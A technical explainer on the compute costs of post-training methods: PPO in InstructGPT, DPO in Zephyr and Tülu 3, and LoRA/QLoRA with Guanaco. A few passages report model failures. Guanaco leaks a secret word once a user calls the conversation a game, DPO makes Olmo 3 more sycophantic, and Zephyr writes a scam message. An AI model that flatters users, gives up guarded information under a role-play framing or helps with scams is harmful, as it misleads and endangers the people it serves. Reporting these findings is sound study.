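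PPO-ptx therefore reduced the performance tax by using more compute. The extra compute was about 51 petaflop/s-days by the estimate above, several times what the human-feedback part of the run used. That is only 1.4 percent of pretraining compute, which supports Ouyang and colleagues' description of RLHF as a low-tax technique. Labelers liked PPO and PPO-ptx answers about equally, so a developer who cared only about their ratings could have skipped the extra text and most of the run's compute.

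On HellaSwag, the aligned model scored higher than GPT-3, so the performance tax was negative. A later essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, argues that researchers should look for techniques that improve both alignment and capability.

### A small model that people preferred to GPT-3

Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a result that drew attention to these compute figures. The comparison used customers' prompts, and it suggests that OpenAI could please users more by aligning a small model than by making the base model over 100 times larger.

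*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 27.5 petaflop/s-days. The PPO formula, with the same sequence lengths, gives about 0.8 petaflop/s-days for its PPO-ptx run. Together, the two stages took less than 1 percent of the compute used to pretrain the large GPT-3. The small model's PPO-ptx run took about 3 percent as much compute as its pretraining. This share was higher than the large model's because OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward and value models for every policy, and these accounted for most of the smallest policy's PPO compute.

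The style of many test prompts favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. OpenAI got similar results with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and with labelers who had produced none of the training data. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions closed part of the gap without any training, reducing the largest InstructGPT's win rate from 85 to 71 percent.

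A preference for the small model's answers also doesn't mean it knew as much. Without solved examples in the prompt, the small InstructGPT scored 55 percent on HellaSwag, against 78 percent for the large GPT-3, and 45 against 64 on SQuADv2. More than half of the customer prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where following the request matters a great deal. OpenAI described the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts.

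Davidson and colleagues estimated that matching InstructGPT's gain in human preference by enlarging GPT-3 would take more than 3,900 times the training compute. They called this measure overly optimistic, because human preference is what RLHF optimizes, and they found little or no gain on many other language benchmarks. The estimate is good evidence that pretraining is an inefficient way to teach instruction-following, but it provides little evidence about general ability.

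InstructGPT's 1.8 percent is mainly the compute used to make the model helpful, so it is even less useful for estimating the compute that safety training needs. When labelers judged answers for the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that order only for the final evaluations. Only 0.4 percent of the reward model's training prompts contained an explicit safety constraint, and OpenAI left training the model to refuse harmful requests for later work.

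### How the recipe has changed since 2022

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on 18 times as many tokens as GPT-3. If GPT-3 had been pretrained on that many, the same post-training would have been about 0.1 percent of pretraining compute instead of InstructGPT's 1.8 percent. Longer pretraining can therefore explain much of the drop to under 0.2 percent in DeepSeek-V3, even if post-training didn't shrink.

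Reinforcement learning now often takes less compute per token as well. *RPEG* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the compute used by the value model. The value model can share most of its weights with the policy, or group relative policy optimization (GRPO) can remove it altogether. GRPO generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer with the others. With a full-size reward model, GRPO lowers the compute from 20N to 12N per token. RLVR also removes the reward model's 2N.

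GRPO still has to generate every answer one token at a time, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck GRPO shares with PPO. Reasoning models also write far more than the 1,000 tokens that OpenAI allowed InstructGPT, so total compute can be much larger even if each token takes less. DPO needs no rollouts, and its compute profile is much closer to that of SFT.

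## Direct preference optimization: Zephyr and the comparison with PPO

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it avoids the slow generation step of RLHF. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a DPO run usually takes less than 0.1% of pretraining compute. However, models often improve more when they train on answers they generate during training.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

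RLHF maximizes the average reward minus the β penalty for moving away from the reference model, normally the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to this problem. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

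Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt x add up to one. Calculating it is impractical, because the sum covers every text the model could write. Solving the equation for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward model loss that OpenAI used for InstructGPT depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same Z(x) term, so it cancels. Putting the rest into that loss, with the model in training, π, in place of the ideal one, gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

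loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer is under the model in training than under the reference model, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. As in the reward model's loss, σ turns the difference into a probability that the preferred answer wins. β sets how far the model must move from the reference to reach a given loss.

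At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, making the preferred answer 100 times as likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely lowers the loss to 0.34. In a 300-token answer, this requires changing each token's probability by only about 1.5 percent on average.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

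The derivation shows that RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution if human preferences follow the assumed formula, but not that training on a limited set of pairs will reach it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, point out that there is no theoretical guarantee of how much lowering DPO's loss raises the expected reward. In small-scale experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single questions.

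### The compute for a preference pair

Training the model takes 6N FLOP per token, and the reference model's forward pass adds 2N, for a total of 8N. Both models process the prompt twice, once with each answer, so a pair takes 16N FLOP for each token of sequence length. That is about 2.7 times the 6N for an SFT example of the same length.

Reported training times roughly fit the formula. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 for DPO on one H100, a ratio of 3.0. The paper used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, so the ratio is a loose check on the formula for full training.

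PPO takes 20N FLOP per token when its four models are the same size. Training on a preference pair therefore takes only a fifth less arithmetic than training on a PPO episode of the same length. DPO's advantage in GPU-hours must come mostly from avoiding slow, token-by-token generation or from training on fewer examples.

As an example, take a 7-billion-parameter model and 60,000 pairs, with 500 tokens in each prompt and answer together:

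- The run processes 60,000 × 2 × 500 = 60 million tokens.
- At 8N, or 56 billion FLOP per token, it takes 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.04 petaflop/s-days.
- One H100 at 40 percent utilization finishes in about 2.4 hours.
- If pretraining used 2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the share is 0.004 percent.

If every sequence were 2,048 tokens long, the run would take nearly 10 hours and the share would be 0.016 percent. A real run came close to this upper figure. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports about 40 GPU-hours for one pass of full training over 209,000 pairs with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, or 11.5 GPU-hours per 60,000 pairs. The Allen Institute pretrained that model on 6 trillion tokens, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). At the 41 percent utilization measured for the larger Olmo 3, pretraining would take about 170,000 H100 GPU-hours, so the 40-hour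 DPO run equals 0.02 percent of pretraining.

DPO also needs less memory than PPO, which holds four models, and caching reduces the requirement further. The reference model and the answers stay fixed during training, so the model's log-probabilities for those answers do too. A developer can run the reference model over the dataset once, store one number for each answer and remove the model from the GPUs. For 60,000 pairs, the stored numbers take up about half a megabyte. At 16 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter reference model takes up 14 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter one takes up 140, more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. PPO can't cache these log-probabilities in advance because it generates new answers during training.

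In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used caching to train their 70-billion-parameter model. They also processed the preferred and rejected answers separately, which lowered peak memory further. Training losses were almost identical with and without the two changes. Caching saves no arithmetic in a single pass over the data, but over three passes it cuts the total from 24N to 20N per token.

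### Zephyr-7B

Zephyr-7B showed early on how little hardware direct preference optimization needs. A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built it in 2023 from Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral AI. The team used no human labelers. Larger models wrote all the training answers and judged which were better (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023).

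SFT used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. An initial model trained on the full set capitalized words incorrectly and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, filtered the data down to about 200,000 conversations, and trained the final model on them for one pass.

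DPO used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by different models and scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one. The team picked the rejected one at random from the other three, instead of always using the worst, to make the task harder and the examples more varied. They trained the final model on these pairs for three passes. After one pass it already ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly, a sign of overfitting, but further passes still improved its chat scores.

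The next table shows the contribution of each stage. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, it compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
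| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Released Zephyr-7B | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Training on the preferred answers alone made the model worse, so the gain came from contrasting them with the rejected ones. But DPO can't replace SFT. Without SFT, the model failed to learn the chat format and filled its replies with stray markers.

Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat (6.86), which Meta had trained with extensive human feedback, but lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo (7.94) and GPT-4 (8.99). It was much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it scored 61.4 against 69.8 for Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 scored both the MT-Bench answers and the preference data used to train Zephyr, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favours long answers and models trained on its own output. The chat results therefore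 probably overstate Zephyr's ability.

The team used 16 A100 processors, and runs typically took 2 to 4 hours. One SFT run and one DPO run together therefore took 64 to 128 GPU-hours, excluding the compute used for GPT-4's judgements. At 40 percent of the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, this is 2.9 to 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP. Counting tokens gives a similar upper estimate of 6.1 × 10^19 FLOP, assuming every sequence filled the 2,048-token limit.

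Mistral AI didn't publish the number of tokens it used to pretrain Mistral 7B, so post-training's share of pretraining compute can only be estimated as a range. The share would be 0.07 to 0.14 percent if pretraining used 1 trillion tokens, and 0.01 to 0.02 percent if it used 8 trillion. Even 0.14 percent is less than a tenth of InstructGPT's 1.8 percent, most of it from training on the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into PPO.

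Tunstall and colleagues spent none of this compute on safety. They aimed to make the model helpful and didn't consider whether it would produce harmful output. When asked to write a scam text message, the model wrote one and added a disclaimer. The team thought that adding examples of harmful requests to the DPO data would probably help. This would have added little compute, but someone would have had to collect the examples.

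### DPO and PPO on the same data

While developing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues compared DPO and PPO using the same prompts. They trained a reward model on one of their DPO datasets and ran PPO against it.

| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | about 28 hours | about 4 hours |
| Nodes of eight GPUs | 2 | 1 |
| GPU-hours | 448 | 32 |
| Average score | similar, slightly lower | similar, slightly higher |

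PPO took 14 times as many GPU-hours as DPO, not counting the reward model. The reward model for the released 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 72 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as the DPO run in the comparison.

The number of training examples probably explains part of the difference. The DPO run for the released 8-billion-parameter model covered 271,000 pairs in 10 hours on one node. If the comparison used a model of the same size, it would have covered about 110,000 pairs in four hours. The PPO settings specify 300,000 episodes, which would take about 3.5 times as many FLOP at equal lengths. The remaining factor of four would come from slow generation and idle processors.

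The similar scores are weaker evidence than the difference in hours, because Lambert and colleagues tried several settings for PPO but trained the reward model only once and didn't try to improve it. They write that a larger budget or more tuning might well have raised PPO's scores. They chose DPO for learning from preferences because each experiment took less compute, and kept PPO for RLVR.

An earlier test in the same project suggests that settings matter more than the choice of method. Starting from an SFT model with an average score of 55.7, PPO scored 54.5 or 55.5, and ordinary DPO scored 55.2. A version of DPO that divides each log-probability by the length of the answer scored anywhere from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on its settings. Good settings are easier to find when each run takes less compute.

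PPO did slightly better than DPO in a larger comparison. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with both methods on each of five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It was 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

PPO also gained an average of 2.3 points in safety over DPO, but almost all of this came from one dataset, the 2023 votes from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare two chatbots. Training on these votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. In these experiments, the choice of preference data affected safety far more than the compute spent training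 on it.

### When fresh answers help

Ordinary DPO trains on answers written in advance, often by other models, and these become less and less like the model's own answers as training changes it. In online DPO, the current model writes several answers, a reward model or a checking program picks a better and a worse one, and the model trains on that pair with the DPO loss.

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and separately on real chat prompts with a reward model. In the semi-online version, the model that writes the answers receives the latest weights only every few updates.

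| Method | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, and both clearly beat offline DPO, by more on chat than on mathematics. Generating new answers during training therefore seems to matter more than the choice between the two losses, and the answers needn't come from the latest version of the model.

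Online DPO has to generate the answers it trains on. Suppose the model writes eight answers to each prompt and a reward model of the same size scores them. For each prompt, writing and scoring the answers takes 32N FLOP per token of sequence length, and training on the best and worst takes 16N. The total of 48N is three times that of offline DPO and half the 96N of GRPO, which trains on all eight answers. If generation takes three times as long per FLOP as training, online DPO needs about five times the GPU time of offline DPO. This is still tiny compared with pretraining if the number of prompts and the length of the answers are modest.

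Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, and their reward model favoured long answers, which may have inflated the chat results. To limit this, they used a length-adjusted reward to choose among saved versions of the model, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length. Training with online DPO only on chat prompts lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 percent.

A developer can get some of the benefit without generating answers during training. Lambert and colleagues had the SFT model write one of the two answers in some of their pairs before DPO began, and average scores improved. But expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by reusing its prompts took about six times the compute and didn't improve the average score.

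### DPO in open models since 2025

Many open models still have a DPO stage, but its purpose has changed. Ettinger and colleagues write that most recent reasoning models had skipped preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as one exception. They kept it for Olmo 3 to improve reasoning beyond what SFT could achieve. Each of their preference pairs matches an answer from a good model with one from a much weaker model, on the theory that the difference in quality matters more than the quality of either answer.

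Ministral 3, a family of small models from Mistral AI, uses online DPO. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that this matched human preferences significantly better than SFT alone or offline DPO, and that it was particularly useful against answers that never end. *Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, which teach the model its identity and output formats because learning these through reinforcement learning would take more compute. *Limite 1B* (2026) likewise describes a short DPO run before reinforcement learning, for a model with a billion parameters. Other developers skip DPO, including Gnani.AI, which went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning.

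DPO takes little compute, but it can still make a model behave worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after DPO, and that RLVR didn't remove this tendency. Preference pairs that combined a strong and a weak model's answers raised the rate more than pairs judged by GPT.

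## LoRA and QLoRA: fine-tuning on a single GPU

An SFT or DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model can finish in a few hours, but training all the weights takes about 84 GB of GPU memory, at a typical 12 bytes per weight. The best consumer graphics cards have 24 to 32 GB. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains a small number of added ones, which cuts memory use several-fold and compute by about a third. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each, which saves more memory but doesn't reduce compute further.

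### Two thin matrices

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that fine-tuning changes each weight matrix in a fairly simple way, so that far fewer numbers can describe the change. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA computes the layer's output h from its input x as:

h = Wx + (α/r) BAx

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64, and α is a constant that scales the added term. Training works as follows:

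1. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. Their product is zero, so the model starts out identical to the base model.
2. Send each input through W and, separately, through A and then B, and add the two results.
3. Work out how A and B should change to reduce the error, and update only those two matrices.
4. After training, either add the scaled product to W, which gives a model of the original size and speed, or keep A and B in a small separate file called an adapter.

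LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, represents each token with 8,192 numbers (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). A square matrix of that width has 67.1 million weights. The LoRA matrices A and B together have 1.05 million weights at rank 64, or 1.6 percent of the original matrix, and 131,072 at rank 8, or 0.2 percent. Rank-64 adapters on all the matrices in the model's layers have about 800 million trainable parameters, 1.2 percent of the model's total.

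### Memory falls several-fold

In ordinary training, the GPU stores each weight, a gradient that gives the direction of the weight's next change, and usually two running averages of past gradients, which the Adam optimizer uses to set the size of the change. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory for fine-tuning LLaMA 65B this way at more than 780 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter. That fits 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the two averages.

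LoRA needs the last 10 of those bytes only for the adapter's parameters. Hu and colleagues reduced GPT-3's training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of the frozen weights alone at 2 bytes each.

### Compute falls by about a third

Ordinary training uses 6N FLOP per token, 2N of which compute the weights' gradients. LoRA skips this step for the frozen weights, but it must still backpropagate through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones, so it uses about 4N FLOP per token.

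Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives the number of multiply-adds per token needed to train one square weight matrix of width d. Full fine-tuning takes 3d², and LoRA with rank r takes 2d² + 6dr. At a width of 8,192 and rank 64, LoRA takes 68 percent as much compute as full fine-tuning.

The saving is smaller when a method also runs the model without training it. The table uses the same rule for the methods in earlier sections and leaves out the small amount of compute the adapters need.

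| Method | Full fine-tuning, FLOP per token | LoRA | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6N | 4N | 33% |
| DPO | 8N | 6N | 25% |
| Reinforcement learning, without grading | 8N | 6N | 25% |
| PPO with four models of equal size | 20N | 16N | 20% |

The DPO row also explains why DPO took 3.0 times as long as SFT in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, which used LoRA. With LoRA, a preference pair takes 12N FLOPs for each token of sequence length, and an SFT example takes 4N.

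Measured speeds improve a little less than the arithmetic suggests. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to raise GPT-3's training speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU, cutting the time per token by a quarter. In reinforcement learning, LoRA does not speed up generation, so if it had cut the training part of Xiaomi's bill for MiMo-V2.6-Pro by a third, the whole bill would have fallen by about 15 percent.

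### What QLoRA adds

With ordinary LoRA, the frozen weights of a 65-billion-parameter model still take up 130 GB. Dettmers and colleagues combined three techniques to fit the training run into 48 GB.

The first is a 4-bit number format called NormalFloat. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and the format places more of them near zero because pretrained weights cluster there in roughly a bell curve. QLoRA splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block. If that value is 0.10, a weight of 0.030 becomes 0.30, which rounds to 0.338, the nearest available value. Multiplying by 0.10 later restores the weight as 0.0338. The rounding error is considerable for a single weight, but adapter training can compensate for much of the combined effect.

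Each block also stores its scale, which is 0.10 in this example. A 32-bit scale adds half a bit per weight. Double quantization compresses the scales to 8 bits, which lowers the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 GB in a 65-billion-parameter model.

QLoRA's paged optimizers move Adam's running averages to main memory when the GPU is about to run out of memory, which can happen with long texts. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of speed at a batch size of 16 but didn't measure when paging would slow training.

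At 4.127 bits per weight, LLaMA 65B takes up about 34 GB. The 800 million adapter parameters need nearly 10 GB more at 12 bytes each, which leaves a few gigabytes for the text being processed. QLoRA converts each matrix back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the run still takes about 4N FLOP per token, plus the conversion.

Storing the weights in 4 bits had little effect on test scores. Across LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters and two training datasets, average MMLU accuracy was 53.0 with 16-bit LoRA, 53.1 with QLoRA and 52.2 with an ordinary 4-bit format. The evidence that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning is weaker. It matched it on T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, but on the 11-billion-parameter T5 it scored 60.9 against 62.0 for full fine-tuning. The QLoRA paper took the 62.0 from earlier work and didn't reproduce it. It left the comparison at 33 and 65 billion parameters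 to others because of the cost.

### Guanaco

The team used QLoRA to fine-tune LLaMA models into a family of chatbots called Guanaco, with SFT alone on 9,209 crowdsourced conversations. The 65-billion-parameter version took 24 hours to train on one professional GPU with 48 GB of memory, and the 33-billion-parameter version took under 12 hours on a 24 GB consumer card.

Guanaco 65B's headline result was 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's performance, based on GPT-4's scores for answers to 80 prompts, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. The result depended on the order of the answers. Guanaco got 101.9 percent when its answer came first and 96.7 percent when ChatGPT's did. Dettmers and colleagues therefore preferred Elo ratings, which come from direct comparisons, as in chess. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 65 percent of comparisons.

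| Model | 80 prompts, GPT-4 as judge | 80 prompts, human judges | 953 prompts, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1348 | 1176 | 1294 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1022 | 1023 | 1008 |
| Guanaco 33B | 992 | 1009 | 1002 |
| ChatGPT | 966 | 916 | 1015 |
| Guanaco 7B | 879 | 1010 | 860 |

GPT-4 rated its own answers much more highly than people did. People ranked the smallest Guanaco model above ChatGPT, but GPT-4 ranked it well below. On the larger set of prompts, ChatGPT ranked slightly above every Guanaco model. Human judges agreed only moderately, and the researchers disagreed about many of the answers.

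Chat ratings also failed to reflect important weaknesses. Guanaco 65B scored 62.2 on MMLU, slightly below its base model's 63.4. When asked to factorize 1833, it said the number was prime and then gave a wrong factorization. The team also told it to keep a word secret. It refused a direct request for the word but revealed it when a user called the conversation a game. The team did little safety evaluation beyond a test of social bias, on which Guanaco did better than LLaMA.

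### The share of pretraining

Touvron and colleagues list 1,022,362 A100 GPU-hours for pretraining LLaMA 65B. This matches their processing speed, since 1.4 trillion tokens at 380 tokens per second on each GPU take about 1.02 million hours. Guanaco's 24 hours of fine-tuning are 0.0023 percent of that. The share is no higher for the 33-billion-parameter model, which took less than 12 hours of fine-tuning against 530,432 of pretraining.

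The share is even smaller when measured in FLOP. The larger run had 1,875 steps of 16 examples, each with at most 512 tokens, or up to 15.4 million tokens in total. At 4N FLOP per token, this comes to 4.0 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 0.0007 percent of the 5.5 × 10^23 used for pretraining. The two percentages differ because the fine-tuning GPU did less than a third as much useful arithmetic per hour as each A100 in Meta's cluster.

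LoRA is only a small part of why this share is so low. Training every weight on the same conversations would have raised it only to 0.0011 percent, still less than a hundredth of InstructGPT's 0.13 percent for SFT. Guanaco's share is low mainly because it was fine-tuned on little data and its base model had a long pretraining run. LoRA mattered because it made the run possible on one GPU. The figures cover only the final run of each model, though the project trained more than 1,000 models.

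### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate for each. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA reduced the loss about as quickly as full fine-tuning and to about the same level. The company has a commercial interest in this result. It announced a LoRA training service, Tinker, in the same week, according to timkellogg.me's *ThinkyMachines* (2025).

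*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found a small but consistent gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The researchers trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss on held-out examples in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement. The researchers work at Baseten, which sells services for running models.

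LoRA's results depend heavily on the learning rate and on which matrices it is applied to. Early users often applied it only to the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had. Thinking Machines found that this learned more slowly than applying it to the other large matrices in each layer, even with the same number of trainable parameters. LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, about 10 times higher in Thinking Machines' tests and 33 times in Baseten's. Training can fail if the rate is too high. Of the 1,008 runs that O'Neill and colleagues planned, 38 didn't improve on the untrained model, and all 38 used LoRA at the highest rate.

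*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. With tuned learning rates, LoRA scored 84.45 percent and full fine-tuning 84.07, a difference too small to matter. Tuning the learning rate had raised LoRA's score by 1.88 points, so a comparison that gives both methods the same rate can make LoRA look worse than it is.

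Large datasets are a more fundamental problem, because an adapter can hold only so much information. Thinking Machines cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter and assumes that a token of training text contains about 1 bit. A rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 700 million parameters, so it could memorize about 1.4 billion tokens by this estimate. Most SFT datasets are smaller than that, but continued pretraining is usually much larger. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested about 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining as well as 100,000 instruction examples. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the base model's abilities. Large batches are another weakness. They increased LoRA's loss more than that of full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

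Reinforcement learning suits LoRA better. In Thinking Machines' mathematics experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The company argues that this is because a reward for a right or wrong answer provides at most about one bit of information, however long the answer. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce its results, but the company's experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and limited the length of answers.

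Other results mostly agree. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which PPO with LoRA matched or slightly exceeded full fine-tuning on LLaMA 7B. *SRPO* (2026) reports that rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8 percent of the full method's score of 73.3 on a competition mathematics test, with about a third of the GPU memory.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. In the reinforcement learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA changed the weights about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning did and left the input and output layers unchanged. A developer who wants to add a narrow skill without disturbing other behaviour may prefer the smaller change.

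### What a consumer card can train in 2026

The next table combines memory measurements from *FinLoRA* (2024) with limits that Dettmers and colleagues, NVIDIA and *LLMQ* (2025) report for particular cards.

| Model size | Method | Memory or card |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | QLoRA, rank 8 | 8.3 GB |
| 33 billion | QLoRA | 24 GB consumer card |
| Up to 40 billion | QLoRA | one NVIDIA Blackwell GPU |
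| 70 billion | QLoRA, rank 8 | about 43 GB |
| 7 billion | Full training, partly in 8 bits | 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti |
| Up to 14 billion | Full training, partly in 8 bits | 24 GB RTX 4090 |

NVIDIA's figure of 40 billion draws on benchmarks of Unsloth, another company's open-source fine-tuning framework, on the RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell card with 32 GB of memory. A 70-billion-parameter model is too large for that card but fits on a 48 GB professional one. The last two rows show that new software has also made full training of smaller models possible on consumer cards.

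Memory use also depends on the length of the training text. For Llama 3.1 8B, NVIDIA lists a maximum of 2,972 tokens for Unsloth with 8 GB of memory and 21,848 with 12 GB. An 8 GB card can therefore handle short conversations but not the long answers that reasoning models learn from.

Mixture-of-experts models save compute but not memory, because the GPU has to hold every expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token, but its 30.5 billion parameters take up about 15 GB at 4 bits. O'Neill and colleagues' rank-64 adapter for it has 2.6 billion parameters, which would need another 31 GB at 12 bytes per parameter. At rank 8 the adapter would need about 4 GB, and the model might just fit on a 24 GB card. The largest models are far too big for a single GPU, since a trillion parameters take up 500 GB even at 4 bits.

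Anyone who can download a base model of moderate size can therefore afford to change its behaviour, and can use a single graphics card to train it to refuse dangerous requests or to comply with them. Dettmers and colleagues hoped this would let more people study language models independently of large companies, but also warned that people could use fine-tuning to cause harm.

LoRA doesn't make the base model cheaper to produce, because it starts from weights that someone else has already trained. With *LLMQ*'s software, an RTX 4090 trains a 7-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens per second. At that speed, it would take about an hour to process as much text as Guanaco's training run used, but more than seven years to process the trillion tokens that Meta used to pretrain LLaMA 7B. Small base models are becoming cheaper for other reasons, such as 8-bit training. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes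 a 2-billion-parameter model pretrained on consumer cards for under $5,090, according to its title, but the run used 96 cards.

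## Tulu 3 and OLMo 2: an open recipe stage by stage

Zephyr and Guanaco each went through one or two stages of post-training. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute released in November 2024, went through three: SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Lambert and colleagues report how many GPUs most of the runs used and for how long. All three stages together took roughly 0.06 to 0.2 percent as much compute as pretraining the Llama 3.1 models they started from. The institute also applied nearly the same recipe to OLMo 2, which it had pretrained itself.

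### The recipe

SFT made two passes over 939,344 examples of up to 4,096 tokens each. The examples cover general chat, mathematics, coding, following precise instructions, safety and several languages. The team kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them, and otherwise had GPT-4o write new ones.

The team ran length-adjusted DPO for one pass over 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model, with at most 2,048 tokens per sequence. For most pairs, GPT-4o rated answers from several models on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.

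Lambert and colleagues introduced RLVR under that name, though earlier work had used the same idea for mathematics alone. Their 29,946 prompts consist of 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as the number of paragraphs. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one earns none, and one that never ends loses 10. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also applies.

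The team ran RLVR with PPO, which requires a value model. They trained a reward model and used it only to initialize the value model, which gave better scores than starting from the DPO model. Adding the reward model's scores to the reward made the results worse.

### GPU-hours by stage

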